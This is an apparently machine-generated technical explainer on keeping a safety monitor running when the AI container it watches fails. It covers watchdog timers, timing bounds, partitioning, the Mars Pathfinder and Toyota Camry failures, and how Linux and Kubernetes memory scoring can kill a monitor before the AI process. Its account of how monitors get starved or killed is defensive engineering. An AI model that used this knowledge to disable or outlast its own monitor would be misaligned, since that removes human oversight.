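# Keeping a safety monitor running when the AI system it watches crashes

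## What a safety monitor needs in order to keep working when the main system fails

A safety monitor is a separate program or device that checks an AI system and can stop or override it. Engineers put monitors on robots, vehicles and software agents because modern AI models depend on a large amount of software, which can fail. The model runs on a library, which runs on drivers for a graphics processor, which run on an operating system. The model or agent and its supporting libraries are held in an isolated software environment called an AI container. A monitor matters most when something in that container fails, but if the two depend on the same memory, processor or power supply, that is also when the monitor is most likely to fail.

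In a warehouse robot, a neural network running in a container might send a speed command to the wheels twenty times a second. The monitor, a much smaller program on the same computer, compares the robot's speed with its distance to the nearest obstacle and can apply the brakes. If the container hangs, the wheels keep turning at the last speed they received. The monitor must then still be running, detect that the commands have stopped, and have a working connection to the brakes. The monitor's purpose is to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can do no harm. For the robot, that means applying the brakes. For an AI agent with access to a company's servers, it might mean cutting the network connection.

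### How an AI container fails

A program with a memory leak keeps requesting memory and never returns it. Nobody sees anything wrong for hours or days. Then the machine runs out of memory, and the operating system either refuses the next request or kills a program to free some. It can kill the monitor, even though the leak is entirely inside the AI container.

An infinite loop uses up processor time. If the computer has one core and nothing forces the looping program to give it up, no other program runs again. On a machine with many cores, the loop occupies one of them, and the monitor suffers only if it needed that one. Deadlock looks much the same from outside because the container also goes quiet. *Watchdog Timers* (Murphy and Barr, 2001) describes groups of tasks that get stuck waiting on one another and hang indefinitely. Deadlocked tasks need not use any processor time, so the monitor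 may keep its full share.

How much a crash stops depends on where it happens. When an ordinary program crashes, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processor and devices) takes back the program's memory and other programs keep running. A crash in the kernel itself, or in a device driver that runs inside it, stops every program on that kernel, including the monitor. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the US aviation regulator and NASA of how to run several flight functions on one computer, describes another risk, the HALT instruction, which stops the processor outright. Processors normally refuse that instruction from ordinary programs, but Rushby cites reports of commodity chips on which some halting instructions got through.

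A failing program can also damage what other software depends on. If it crashes while using a shared device, it may leave the device locked, and having the kernel break the lock helps little if the device is in an inconsistent state. A failing program may also overwrite memory that other software uses. According to Rushby, engineers lost the Phobos I spacecraft when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

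### The watchdog timer

The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, a countdown that triggers a reset or a safe state unless the watched system restarts it in time. Analog Devices' *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers* (2008) explains the usual mechanism, in which a clock steadily advances a counter and the software clears it once per pass through its main loop. If the software stops completing that loop for any reason, the counter overflows and the circuit resets the processor. A heartbeat works the same way with messages. The watched system sends one at regular intervals, and the monitor treats a missing message as a sign that the sender has failed.

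The watchdog works on almost anything because it doesn't depend on what the software does. However, failed software can easily keep it from triggering. In Rushby's account, the Magellan spacecraft fell into a loop that did nothing except restart the watchdog, and it recovered only because other components forced a system reset. *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, a guide by the embedded-systems engineer Ganssle, describes a common version of this failure, in which several tasks die and the only one still running is the task that restarts the timer. The guide also describes an industrial gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. When its code crashed, the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still executing, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the beam. A safe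 state gives little protection if the failed software can cancel it.

A windowed watchdog rejects timer restarts that come too early as well as too late, so it also catches a program racing through a tiny loop or a processor whose clock has started to run too fast. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, in In Compliance Magazine, describes versions that count small timing errors and force a reset only when the errors accumulate. It also notes that a windowed watchdog can miss software that restarts the timer on time but does the wrong work.

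A question-and-answer watchdog is meant to close part of that gap. Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes one inside a chip that drives electric motors in cars. The microcontroller, the small computer being monitored, requests a number called a token from the chip. It runs the token through a fixed series of calculations and sends back four answers, the first three within one time window and the last within another. The chip lowers a failure count when the answers are correct and in order, and raises it when an answer is wrong, out of order, mistimed or missing. When the count reaches a preset limit, the chip can switch off the transistors that feed the motor.

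Passing this test shows that the processor can calculate, keep time and run a routine in sequence, but not much more. There are sixteen tokens with four answers each, and Texas Instruments supplies a complete table of the 64 values for customers who would rather look them up than compute them. Even when the microcontroller computes the answers live, they depend only on the token, so the test doesn't check the steering angle or wheel speed that a neural network has just produced. If the warehouse robot's network commands full speed towards a wall on time, none of the watchdogs described here will detect a fault.

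That limit concerns coverage, the share of the main system's failures that the monitor detects. A watchdog detects missing signals, and better ones also detect disordered ones, but no watchdog can tell whether an output is sensible. Someone has to write that check separately, as with the robot's comparison of speed against distance, and the check needs its own watchdog.

The timer's location matters as much as its type. Most microcontrollers include a watchdog timer on the chip at no extra cost. It usually shares the processor's clock, and in many designs the software can switch it off, so Analog Devices warns that runaway code can disable the watchdog "and then continue its rampage". An external watchdog is a separate chip with its own clock and its own wire to the reset line. It costs a little more but survives failures that stop the whole processor, unless a designer wires its "disable"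 input back to the processor. Koopman (2010), in *effective use of external watchdog*, argues for using both. The on-chip timer, with a short limit, catches ordinary software hangs, and the external one, with a longer limit, covers the rarer failure that disables both the processor and its internal watchdog.

A reset clears only temporary faults. Failed hardware can make a system reset endlessly, so Murphy and Barr suggest counting the resets and stopping after a fixed number. A machine that can hurt someone must then go to its safe state and stay there.

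### How quickly the monitor must act

A watchdog cannot detect a failure instantly, because it has to wait long enough to distinguish a dead system from a slow one. Suppose a monitor checks for heartbeats every P milliseconds and tolerates silence for W milliseconds. In the worst case the AI container halts just after sending a heartbeat, so the full W must pass before the silence counts as a failure. If W runs out just after one of the monitor's checks, the next check comes P later. The monitor therefore detects any halt within W + P. Call the time it needs to reach the safe state A, and the time the hazard takes to develop H. The monitor is fast enough if

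W + P + A < H.

In the robot example, suppose heartbeats arrive every 50 milliseconds (the numbers here are invented but plausible). The monitor tolerates 160 milliseconds of silence, enough for two lost messages and a slightly late third, and checks every 20 milliseconds. The brakes take 100 milliseconds to engage, so the total delay is up to 280 milliseconds. If the robot can run uncontrolled for 300 milliseconds before it becomes unable to stop short of a person, the design meets this limit with 20 milliseconds to spare.

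There is little room to improve it. Cutting W to 60 milliseconds would save time, but then a single lost message would stop the robot, and operators who see many false stops tend to lengthen the timeout or turn the monitor off. If heartbeats cross a network, the worst transit delay is also added to the left side of the inequality.

Manufacturers publish the same calculation using their own terms. Texas Instruments gives the maximum detection time for its motor chip as the failure limit multiplied by the combined length of the two answer windows. That is 33 milliseconds with both windows at 5.5 milliseconds and a limit of three, and 616 milliseconds with all three settings at their maximum. The same chip can therefore pass or fail the condition depending on how those settings are configured.

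All of this assumes that the monitor checks every P milliseconds. If a loop in the AI container can keep the monitor off the processor for an extra 30 milliseconds, the robot's total rises to 310 milliseconds and the design fails. If the delay has no upper limit, nobody can calculate a total.

### Partitions, and the two kinds of isolation

A partition is a fixed share of a machine's processors, memory and devices, given to one set of software. Fault isolation means that a failure in one partition does not disturb another. Aircraft designers used to get this isolation with almost no extra work. Rushby describes the traditional arrangement, in which autopilot, autothrottle and flight management each had a separate computer, so a fault in one had few ways to reach the others. The separate computers added weight, used more power and needed more maintenance, and the major functions of a large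 transport aircraft could have as many as fifty processors among them. When designers moved several functions onto one shared computer, they had to restore the separation in software and hardware.

The separation kernel comes from computer security. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed it as a small kernel that makes the partitions on one computer behave like separate machines joined only by declared channels. From the inside, a partition should be indistinguishable from a physically separate computer. Rushby also proposed checking this by cutting every declared channel between two partitions and proving that they are then completely isolated. If they are, no undeclared channel existed. The microkernel seL4, which has machine-checked proofs, is a later product of this line of work.

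Rushby's own example shows that isolation has two parts, memory and processor time. The kernel in that example, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each partition a fixed region of memory and kept the others out. But it did no scheduling, and each partition ran until it chose to hand over the processor, so an infinite loop in one would have kept the others from ever running again. Rushby accepted this for a dedicated security device, calling denial of service a reliability issue and not a security one, but it would make the kernel unsuitable for a safety monitor.

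The kernel had spatial isolation, which prevents one partition from reading or writing another's memory or devices, so a crashing container could not overwrite the monitor. It lacked temporal isolation, which limits how long one partition can delay another, so a container stuck in a loop could keep the monitor from running. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes two ways to break temporal isolation from IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems. One is taking too much processor time. The other, which people tend to forget, is blocking another program by locking something both programs need.

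A program with a memory leak doesn't touch other programs' data, but it can use up the memory they need. If each partition has a fixed memory quota, a leak in the AI container exhausts only that container's memory. Linux sets these quotas for containers through control groups, or cgroups. Processor time is usually divided by a fixed schedule. The kernel sets a timer before it gives a partition the processor and takes the processor back when the timer expires, whether or not the partition has finished.

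The rota can make the monitor fail the timing condition. Rushby gives the example of a partition that receives 20 milliseconds in every 100. A robot monitor that ran on that schedule and checked once per turn would have a P of 100 milliseconds, which would bring the sum from earlier to 360 milliseconds against a limit of 300. It would brake too late even if it were perfectly isolated. The designer would have to give the monitor shorter, more frequent turns, which would add switching overhead.

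Several kinds of software can enforce partitions. One is a hypervisor, which sits beneath the operating systems and runs several virtual machines on one computer. If the AI container and the monitor run in different virtual machines, the monitor's operating system keeps running when the container's operating system crashes. Two ordinary containers on one Linux machine lack this protection because they share a kernel. Cesarano and colleagues use the term partitioning hypervisor for the strictest type, which divides processor and memory in advance, offers as few services as possible and allows communication only through declared channels.

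Hardware can bypass all of these protections. Many fast devices copy data directly into memory, and on some machines those copies skip the checks that confine ordinary programs. The Secure User Environment banned such devices. Few AI systems could work under that ban, since graphics processors move data this way. In a later study, Rushby suggests restricting the addresses that each device can reach, and modern processors often include a unit that does this.

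Rushby's 1999 study also states that software in one partition should behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. This standard suits safety monitors well because an engineer could test a monitor with the other partitions empty and rely on the result when an AI container fails in one of them. Rushby concedes that the standard needs loosening where partitions communicate, and a monitor always communicates with the system it watches. In that case, he advises assuming that the sender can write anything into the shared buffer at any time. Otherwise, a malformed heartbeat sent through the intended channel could hang the monitor.

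### Four questions for every case

Whether a monitor keeps working through a failure depends on whether it stays running, detects the failure, and can act on it, and on what it still shares with the main system.

Liveness means that the monitor is still running and meeting its deadlines. To notice a failure, the monitor needs coverage of it. To act, it needs a path to the safe state that does not pass through the failed part. The safe state is not always a stop. Ganssle mentions pacemakers, where backup hardware might have to supply a few beats during a reset, and an aircraft has to keep flying. The Simplex architecture handles such cases by handing control from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one.

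The more a monitor shares with the main system, the less its other safeguards can be trusted. A common-cause failure is one event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, that disables both the main system and its monitor. According to In Compliance Magazine, a watchdog inside the main chip is usually exposed to such failures because it shares the chip's clock, memory and power supply. Partitioning does not remove these shared dependencies. Rushby states that partitioning protects against faults in neighbouring software, and that only duplicate hardware protects against the loss of the processor.

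Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. In a fail-closed design, the main system stops, for example because a vehicle's wheels turn only while the monitor keeps sending an enable signal. In a fail-open design, the main system continues unmonitored. Designs are fail-open by default, because when a monitor acts only in emergencies, its failure looks the same as normal operation. Fail-closed designs cause unnecessary stops, and they are safe only if stopping is safe.

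The Clementine spacecraft lost most of its fuel in May 1994 when, according to Ganssle, its processor locked up, probably after a software crash, and left one or more thrusters firing. The designers had written a software timeout to stop a runaway thruster, but it ran on the same processor and hung too. The monitor therefore failed open, and the firing continued. Controllers on Earth noticed when the data turned to nonsense and then froze. For twenty minutes they sent software resets, which had no effect on the hung processor. A hardware reset then closed the valves, with the tanks almost dry and the craft spinning at 80 revolutions a minute. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the project had chosen not to use it, over the objections of the lead software designer. The team later wished they had used it, though they thought a simple one might have missed this failure.

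## Watchdogs inside the main computer: Mars Pathfinder and Toyota's throttle controller

Clementine's software timeout failed because it ran on the processor that had hung. Engineers still put watchdogs and similar checks inside the main computer because they cost almost nothing there, and two such cases are documented in unusual detail. On the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, a software check kept running and detected a stalled program within an eighth of a second, but its only response was to restart the entire computer. The watchdog timer in the 2005 Toyota Camry also kept running, but an engineer who studied the car's source code for a lawsuit concluded that the timer could not detect when the program that set the throttle had stopped running.

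Both machines divided their software into tasks, small programs that take turns on one processor. The operating system chooses which task runs next, mostly by priority. When a more important task becomes ready, the system interrupts a less important one and lets it continue later.

### How a weather instrument reset a spacecraft

Pathfinder landed in July 1997, and its computer began to reset itself while it was collecting weather data. Reeves, who had led the flight software team, explained why that December in a long email, *What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1997), after a second-hand version had started to circulate.

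One processor controlled the whole spacecraft. It exchanged data with the thrusters, the radar altimeter, the weather instrument and other devices over a shared data bus, in a cycle that repeated every 125 milliseconds. Two tasks managed this traffic. In each cycle, bc_dist collected the results and passed them to the tasks that needed them, and then bc_sched set up the traffic for the next cycle. Each also checked that the other had finished, so bc_sched acted as a monitor for bc_dist, with a deadline in every cycle.

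The bc_sched task had the highest priority on the spacecraft, apart from one of the operating system's own tasks. The task that controlled entry and landing came next, and bc_dist was third. The weather task and the other science tasks ranked near the bottom.

Most tasks picked up bus data from an area of shared memory. The weather task was the exception, because it received its data through a pipe, a message queue supplied by the commercial operating system VxWorks. VxWorks protected part of the pipe machinery with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Any other task that needs the lock has to wait. The resets happened like this:

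1. The weather task took the lock while it was preparing to wait for messages. It was about to release the lock when several medium-priority tasks became ready, and the operating system gave them the processor. The weather task stopped with the lock still in its possession.
2. The bus traffic for that cycle finished and bc_dist woke up. It outranked the medium-priority tasks, so it ran at once.
3. When bc_dist tried to put the newest weather data into the pipe, it needed the lock and had to wait.
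4. The medium-priority tasks were now the most important tasks able to run, and they carried on. The weather task, the only one that could release the lock, got no processor time.
5. bc_sched woke up to prepare the next cycle and found that bc_dist had not finished. It declared an error, and the computer reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion. A high-priority task waits for a low-priority one, which waits for medium-priority tasks that don't use the lock. On Pathfinder, the weather task needed only a moment to finish with the lock, but bc_dist had to wait as long as the medium-priority tasks had work to do, even though nothing had crashed and no task was looping. This kind of blocking is the less obvious of the two ways to break temporal isolation described earlier.

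Each reset reinitialised all the hardware and software and ended the activities that controllers on Earth had ordered. Data already in memory survived as long as the power stayed on, but the rest of that day's work had to wait until the next day. This was a drastic response to one late message to a weather instrument. Dropping the message or restarting only the weather task would have been less disruptive, but the check could detect only that bc_dist was late, not why.

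### Finding the fault and fixing it

The team had left a recording tool in the flight software, which logged events such as interrupts and operations on pipes. bc_sched already contained an instruction to stop the recording and output the log when this error occurred, but the log was too large to send to Earth from the spacecraft. In the laboratory, the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on unmodified software and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. Reeves writes that the priority inversion was obvious from the log.

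The fix was an option called priority inheritance. When a low-priority task holds a lock that a more important task is waiting for, the operating system temporarily raises the holder to the waiting task's priority. On Pathfinder, the weather task would have outranked the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock. This would have limited the wait to the time the weather task needed the lock, however busy the rest of the spacecraft was.

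VxWorks already offered this option, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off for this type of lock to gain speed. The only practical way to turn it on was to change a global setting, which also affected every other lock of that type created afterwards. The team therefore asked Wind River to look for side effects and ran its own extensive tests. It then sent the spacecraft only the differences between the old and new software.

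The engineers had seen the problem before landing, but they could not reproduce it and ranked it below the landing software. Pre-launch tests had also loaded the computer less heavily than the real mission did, because data rates from the surface were higher than anyone had expected. In *Priority Inversion*, a shorter account published in 1999, Reeves defends the ranking because the team knew the spacecraft could survive a reset. They had designed it to go through several resets during its descent through the Martian atmosphere, and had tested that. A reset is a reasonable response only if someone has made the machine safe to reset, so his argument is sound as far as it goes, though he is defending his own team's decision.

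Pathfinder also shows that high priority alone does not keep a monitor running. bc_sched kept running because it outranked the busy tasks and did not need the lock. bc_dist also outranked them, but it stalled waiting for the lock. If bc_sched had written to the same pipe, it could have stalled too, and the deadline check would not have run. A robot's safety monitor faces this risk if it reads sensor data through a queue that the AI software can lock. The designer can avoid it by giving the monitor its own copy of the data, or at least by setting a time limit on every wait for a lock.

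### The Camry's throttle and its 24 tasks

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which sets engine power by controlling how much air the engine takes in. Toyota replaced that linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Sensors read the pedal, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a small motor moves the valve. For decades before that, drivers had complained of cars accelerating on their own, and after 2009 the complaints about Toyotas became a national controversy in the United States.

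In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an embedded-systems engineer who had examined Toyota's source code with his colleagues over about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, describes a main processor with 24 tasks that should all be running whenever the engine is on. Some fired the spark plugs and one drove the throttle motor. The court kept the name of the most important task secret, so everybody called it Task X.

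Task X read the accelerator pedal and calculated the throttle position every 8 milliseconds. It also ran the cruise control and much else, and Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported from the trial that Barr called it the "kitchen-sink" task. Task X wrote the throttle position to memory, and the motor control task read it and moved the throttle to match.

The operating system kept one bit in memory for each task to record whether it was alive. If something changed a task's bit from 1 to 0, the operating system stopped running that task while the rest of the software carried on. If the task was Task X, the number in memory stopped changing, and the motor control task kept holding the throttle at the last position. Pressing or releasing the accelerator then had no effect. The warehouse robot has the same fault when its wheels keep turning at the last speed they received.

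Radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) estimates how often dangerous hardware faults occur. Koopman, who wrote the advice on external watchdogs described earlier, also testified for the plaintiffs. He assumes 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours of operation for each chip, and 430,000 Camrys from one model year, each driven an hour a day. That makes about 157 million hours and 31 dangerous faults a year, or one every 11.6 days. Few of these would hit Task X's bit, and he says his numbers are only approximate. Still, a fault too rare to appear in testing can occur regularly in a large fleet.

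Software can do the same damage. A program keeps its temporary working data in an area of memory called the stack, and if the stack overflows, it overwrites whatever lies next to it. In the Camry, the operating system's own data lay next to the stack. Barr calculated that the stack could become 94 per cent full, not counting functions that call themselves, which can use much more.

Toyota mirrored many important values, meaning it stored a second copy of each and compared the two. According to Barr, however, it did not mirror the operating system's record of live tasks or the number that set the throttle.

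### What the vehicle tests found

Barr presented road tests by Loudon, a member of the plaintiffs' team, in which Task X died. In one, a car with a set speed of 68 miles an hour accelerated past 90 with its throttle stuck open, and no fail-safe acted during the roughly 30 seconds this lasted. In another, the task died at about 45 miles an hour while the driver had a foot lightly on the brake. The accelerator no longer affected the speed, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver lifted the foot fully off the brake.

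Barr also showed what happened after the death of each of the 24 tasks, one at a time. His table draws on the source code and on vehicle tests by both Loudon and Toyota's own expert, Arora. Its results come down to four kinds:

| Result when one task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Not detected in at least one vehicle test | 15 |
| Engine stalled without any action by the driver | 4 |
| Engine cut or stalled only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
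| Watchdog reset the computer | 1 |

Many of the 15 undetected deaths were probably not dangerous. Eight of those tasks only switched the spark on or off for a single cylinder, and losing one would presumably make the engine run badly but not speed up the car. Task X belongs in the third row because a fail-safe caught its death only if the brake pedal's position then changed.

### Why the watchdog kept restarting

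Barr found that a timer interrupt restarted the main processor's hardware watchdog. A timer interrupt is a signal from a hardware clock that makes the processor pause its current work and run a short routine. The clock does not depend on the tasks, so the routine ran and restarted the watchdog even if most of the tasks had stopped, and the watchdog never expired.

The watchdog's timer was counting throughout and its wire to the reset line worked, so it would have caught a processor that stopped completely. But by the count in Barr's table, it detected the death of only one task in 24, about 4 per cent. That figure treats every task's death as equally likely, and nobody knows the true proportions. Testing a watchdog alone can show that it is running, but not which failures will make it expire.

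The software did check for an overloaded processor, but Koopman points out that this was little help, since a dead task makes the processor less busy. Barr adds that the check could let an overload continue for up to 1.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 68 miles an hour to travel about 45 metres. The operating system also returned error codes that could have revealed a dead task, but both experts say the software ignored them.

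NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), an earlier study for the US road-safety regulator, instead states that the software restarted the watchdog from its lowest-priority task, so that the processor would reset if it was too busy to reach that task. Barr's table fits his own version better. In it, the only task whose death led to a watchdog reset was named for running every millisecond, and designers rarely give such a frequent task the lowest priority. Even if NASA's description is right, the death of Task X would not trigger a reset, because the lowest-priority task would get more processor time than before and would go on restarting the watchdog.

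### Fail-safes in the wrong place

The Camry also had five fail-safe modes, by the NASA team's count, ranging from limited pedal control to complete engine shutdown. One cut the fuel if the engine ran fast while the pedal was released. According to Barr, all five ran inside Task X, so if that task died, the throttle calculation and the software meant to catch its errors would both stop.

Koopman explains the mistake in terms of fault containment regions, parts of a system built so that a fault inside one stays inside it. A single fault can do any amount of damage within its region, including to the code meant to detect it. A region therefore cannot reliably detect its own faults, and the check has to be in a different region.

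Toyota did have a second region, a separate monitor chip on the same circuit board. The chip could stop the throttle motor, which ran only while both the main processor and the monitor chip enabled it. Its weakness was again coverage. Barr says that three of its checks became useless once Task X died, because they no longer had information about what the driver wanted. The remaining one, the brake echo check, compared the state of the brake pedal with the state that the main processor reported back. After Task X died, the reported state froze. If the driver then pressed the brake, the chip detected the mismatch and cut the engine's power. If the driver's foot was already on the brake, there was no mismatch until the foot came off completely.

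A driver in a runaway car is unlikely to do that. Pumping the brakes does not help either, because with the throttle wide open it uses up the vacuum that assists braking. Koopman cites the regulator's measurements of the pedal force needed to hold a car against a wide-open throttle, which was 15 to 44 pounds with the vacuum intact and averaged 175 pounds without it. Toyota's expert called the brake echo check a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that nobody would design a fail-safe that waits for the driver to act after the acceleration has begun, and the check is surely a poor one for that reason.

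### The dispute over the cause

The tests support the claim that the watchdog would not reset the computer if Task X died. The evidence that Task X ever died in a customer's car is much weaker.

In 2010 the regulator had asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a review of the regulator's work, explains why the question was hard to settle. Over more than two decades, the regulator had traced some complaints to stuck cables or floor mats and attributed most of the others to drivers who pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. These drivers often report that the brakes failed too, and their cars show no fault afterwards.

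NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. They also found no Toyota that reproduced the problem naturally. But they considered an undetected malfunction of the main processor a possible cause, and wrote that failing to prove an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur." Ray LaHood, then the transportation secretary, went further than NASA and announced that there was no electronic cause.

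According to Barr, the NASA team also worked from wrong information about the 2005 Camry. It believed that the main processor's memory could correct flipped bits, that Toyota had mirrored all the critical values, and that the stack was less than half full. The team's software study lasted about four months and did not cover the monitor chip's software.

Barr's conclusion went further than his tests. He told the jury that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause of the crash, which is the standard of proof in a civil trial. In a statement after the verdict, carried in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he said that his team had found the specific defects that NASA had been unable to find. But in his slides for the jury, he conceded that he could not identify the specific defects with certainty, because restarting the car erases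 the evidence. NASA had also observed that the car kept no record of its software's state.

The theory only explains this crash if the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped running and never came fully off it. Barr argued that people who pump the brakes often don't lift their foot completely, and the plaintiffs pointed to 150 feet of skid marks. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and that its fail-safes would catch any realistic fault. An engineer who later reviewed the testimony and slides called the theory of causation not credible. Several car manufacturers have since hired that engineer's company.

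The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, half to the driver and half to the estate of the passenger who died. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages and continued to deny that its system was defective. Koopman, one of the plaintiffs' experts, notes that the jurors were not engineers. Their verdict is therefore weak evidence about what happened in that car. The finding about the watchdog doesn't depend on the verdict, and Barr says that Toyota's expert never rebutted that part of his analysis.

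### Making every task check in

The remedy was well known when Toyota designed the car. *Toyota's killer firmware*, an October 2013 article in the trade magazine EDN, describes it as requiring every active task to "check in" with the watchdog. Koopman states it as a rule that if any single task dies, the software must be prevented from restarting the timer.

Suppose the warehouse robot's computer runs three tasks. One reads the sensors, one plans the route with a neural network, and one drives the wheels. Each finishes a pass every 20 milliseconds and then raises its own flag in memory. A small routine runs every 50 milliseconds and looks at the flags. If all three are up, it restarts the watchdog and lowers them again. If any flag is down, it leaves the watchdog alone. The watchdog resets the computer after 120 milliseconds without a restart. (These numbers are invented.)

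The planning task finishes a pass at 60 milliseconds and crashes at 70. The last two columns compare the check-in routine with a timer interrupt that restarts the watchdog unconditionally.

| Time (ms) | Sensor flag | Planning flag | Wheel flag | Check-in routine | Timer interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | up | up | up | restarts watchdog | restarts watchdog |
| 100 | up | up | up | restarts watchdog | restarts watchdog |
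| 150 | up | down | up | does nothing | restarts watchdog |
| 200 | up | down | up | does nothing | restarts watchdog |
| 220 | up | down | up | watchdog resets computer | robot drives on |

At 100 milliseconds the planning task has already failed, but its flag is still set from its last pass, so the routine restarts the watchdog once more. A single task failure can therefore delay the reset by at most one interval of the routine plus the watchdog's limit, here 170 milliseconds, which is the W + P of the earlier timing condition. If the reset also applies the brakes and they take 100 milliseconds to engage, the robot stops with 30 of its 300 milliseconds to spare. With the timer interrupt, the delay has no limit.

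Each of the Camry's 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives more than 16 million combinations. Barr used that number to argue that no amount of road testing could cover them all. A check-in routine does not need to tell the combinations apart, because it does not restart the watchdog if even one flag is missing. The routine also fails closed: if it dies, nothing restarts the watchdog and the computer resets.

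The details are hard to get right. Tasks run at different rates, so the expected interval for each flag has to be set separately. Some of the Camry's tasks, judging by names such as "10° task", appear to have run in time with the engine's rotation, so they would not be expected to check in when the engine was stopped. A programmer can also put the line that raises the flag in the wrong place. If a task raises its flag inside a small loop and gets stuck there, it will check in forever, much as the Magellan spacecraft's software did.

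Resetting the computer was a sensible response in the Camry because every reset switches off the throttle motor. Barr says that at speed a driver would barely notice the brief drop in engine revolutions. But like other watchdogs, one that relies on check-ins would miss a task that keeps running and produces wrong results. If Task X calculated the wrong throttle angle every 8 milliseconds, it would still check in on time.

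That takes a separate check on the output. Barr proposed one for Toyota's monitor chip, which would reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The check does not depend on detecting which task has failed, or whether any has. He told the jury that it would have cost nothing per car, because the chip already had the memory, processing time and electrical connections to run it.

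## An AI container and its monitor on one Linux host

Most AI software runs on Linux servers, and the usual way to monitor it is to run the monitor in a second container on the same machine. This needs no extra hardware, but it separates the AI and its monitor less than the word "container" suggests. A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a private view of files, network connections and other processes. It has no operating system of its own, so both containers depend on the same kernel for memory, processor time and devices, much as all 24 of Toyota's tasks depended on one operating system.

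The kernel limits the resources each container can use through control groups (cgroups). An administrator sets a limit by writing a number to a file that belongs to the group, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes. Many operators leave this to Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes places containers in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on one machine, and a program called the kubelet manages that machine's pods.

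### A memory leak on a 64 GB host

In an invented example, a server has 64 GB of memory. The operating system and other services use 3.5 GB and the monitor uses 0.5 GB. The AI container starts at 20 GB and leaks 2 GB an hour. Linux sets no memory limit on a container's cgroup by default, so after 20 hours the AI container holds 60 GB and the server's memory is full.

The kernel first tries to reclaim memory. It discards copies of files that it can read from disk again, and it moves idle data to disk if the administrator has set aside space for that. If this doesn't free enough, the kernel runs the out-of-memory (OOM) killer, which selects a process and ends it.

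The kernel uses a score to choose which process to kill. According to the Arch Linux manual page *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, each process gets a number from 0 to 1000 that roughly reflects its share of the memory it may use, so a process using half of it scores 500. The scoring is meant to kill the task "which will lead to the most memory freeing", according to the Linux kernel's *oom* patch that introduced it. An administrator can raise or lower a process's score, and an adjustment of −1000 exempts the process from being killed this way.

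In the example, the AI process scores 938 and the monitor 8, so the kernel kills the AI process and the monitor keeps running, without any configuration. But the kernel scores individual processes rather than whole containers. If the AI container consists of 200 worker processes with 0.3 GB each, every worker scores about 5, and the kernel kills the monitor before any of them. This frees 0.5 GB, which the leak uses up in 15 minutes.

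Kubernetes changes the scores. For each container, an operator can state a memory request, the amount the container should need, and a limit, the most it may use. Kubernetes' *Pod Quality of Service Classes* sorts pods into three classes on this basis. A pod is Guaranteed if every container in it has a request equal to its limit, for both memory and processor time. It is BestEffort if nobody has set any requests or limits, and Burstable otherwise. Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction* gives the adjustments: −997 for Guaranteed, 1000 for BestEffort, and for Burstable a number that falls as the request grows. Apart from rounding and some limits at the extremes, the score of a Burstable or BestEffort container works out as

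1000 + 1000 × (memory used − memory requested) / host's memory.

A BestEffort container is treated as requesting no memory. The kernel therefore kills whichever container is furthest above its request, which can be the monitor. The table shows how this applies when the 64 GB run out.

| Set-up | Highest score in the AI container | Monitor's score | The kernel kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain containers, AI in one process | 938 | 8 | AI |
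| Plain containers, AI in 200 processes | 5 | 8 | monitor |
| Kubernetes: AI requests 32 GB, monitor requests nothing | 1438 | 1008 | AI |
| Kubernetes: AI requests 60 GB, monitor requests nothing | 1000 | 1008 | monitor |
| Kubernetes: AI requests 60 GB, monitor is Guaranteed | 1000 | −989 | AI |

An operator who carefully states the AI container's needs and forgets the monitor's has made the monitor the first to go.

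The kubelet usually acts before the kernel does. It checks free memory every 10 seconds and, by default, starts to evict pods (shut them down) when less than 100 MiB remains. The leak in the example takes about three minutes to use the last 100 MiB, so the kubelet has time to act. A leak faster than about 10 MiB a second can use up that memory between two checks, and then the OOM killer has to deal with it.

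The kubelet first evicts pods that exceed their requests, starting with the lowest priority and, within a priority, the largest excess. If the AI container has requested 60 GB and the monitor nothing, the monitor again goes first, because it is the only one of the two above its request. Kubernetes may then create a replacement, usually on a different machine, where the new monitor has nothing to watch. Making the monitor's pod Guaranteed avoids this almost entirely, because the kubelet never evicts a Guaranteed pod for another pod's consumption. It may still have to evict one if system services take more than their share, and it then starts with the lowest priority, so the monitor needs a high priority as well.

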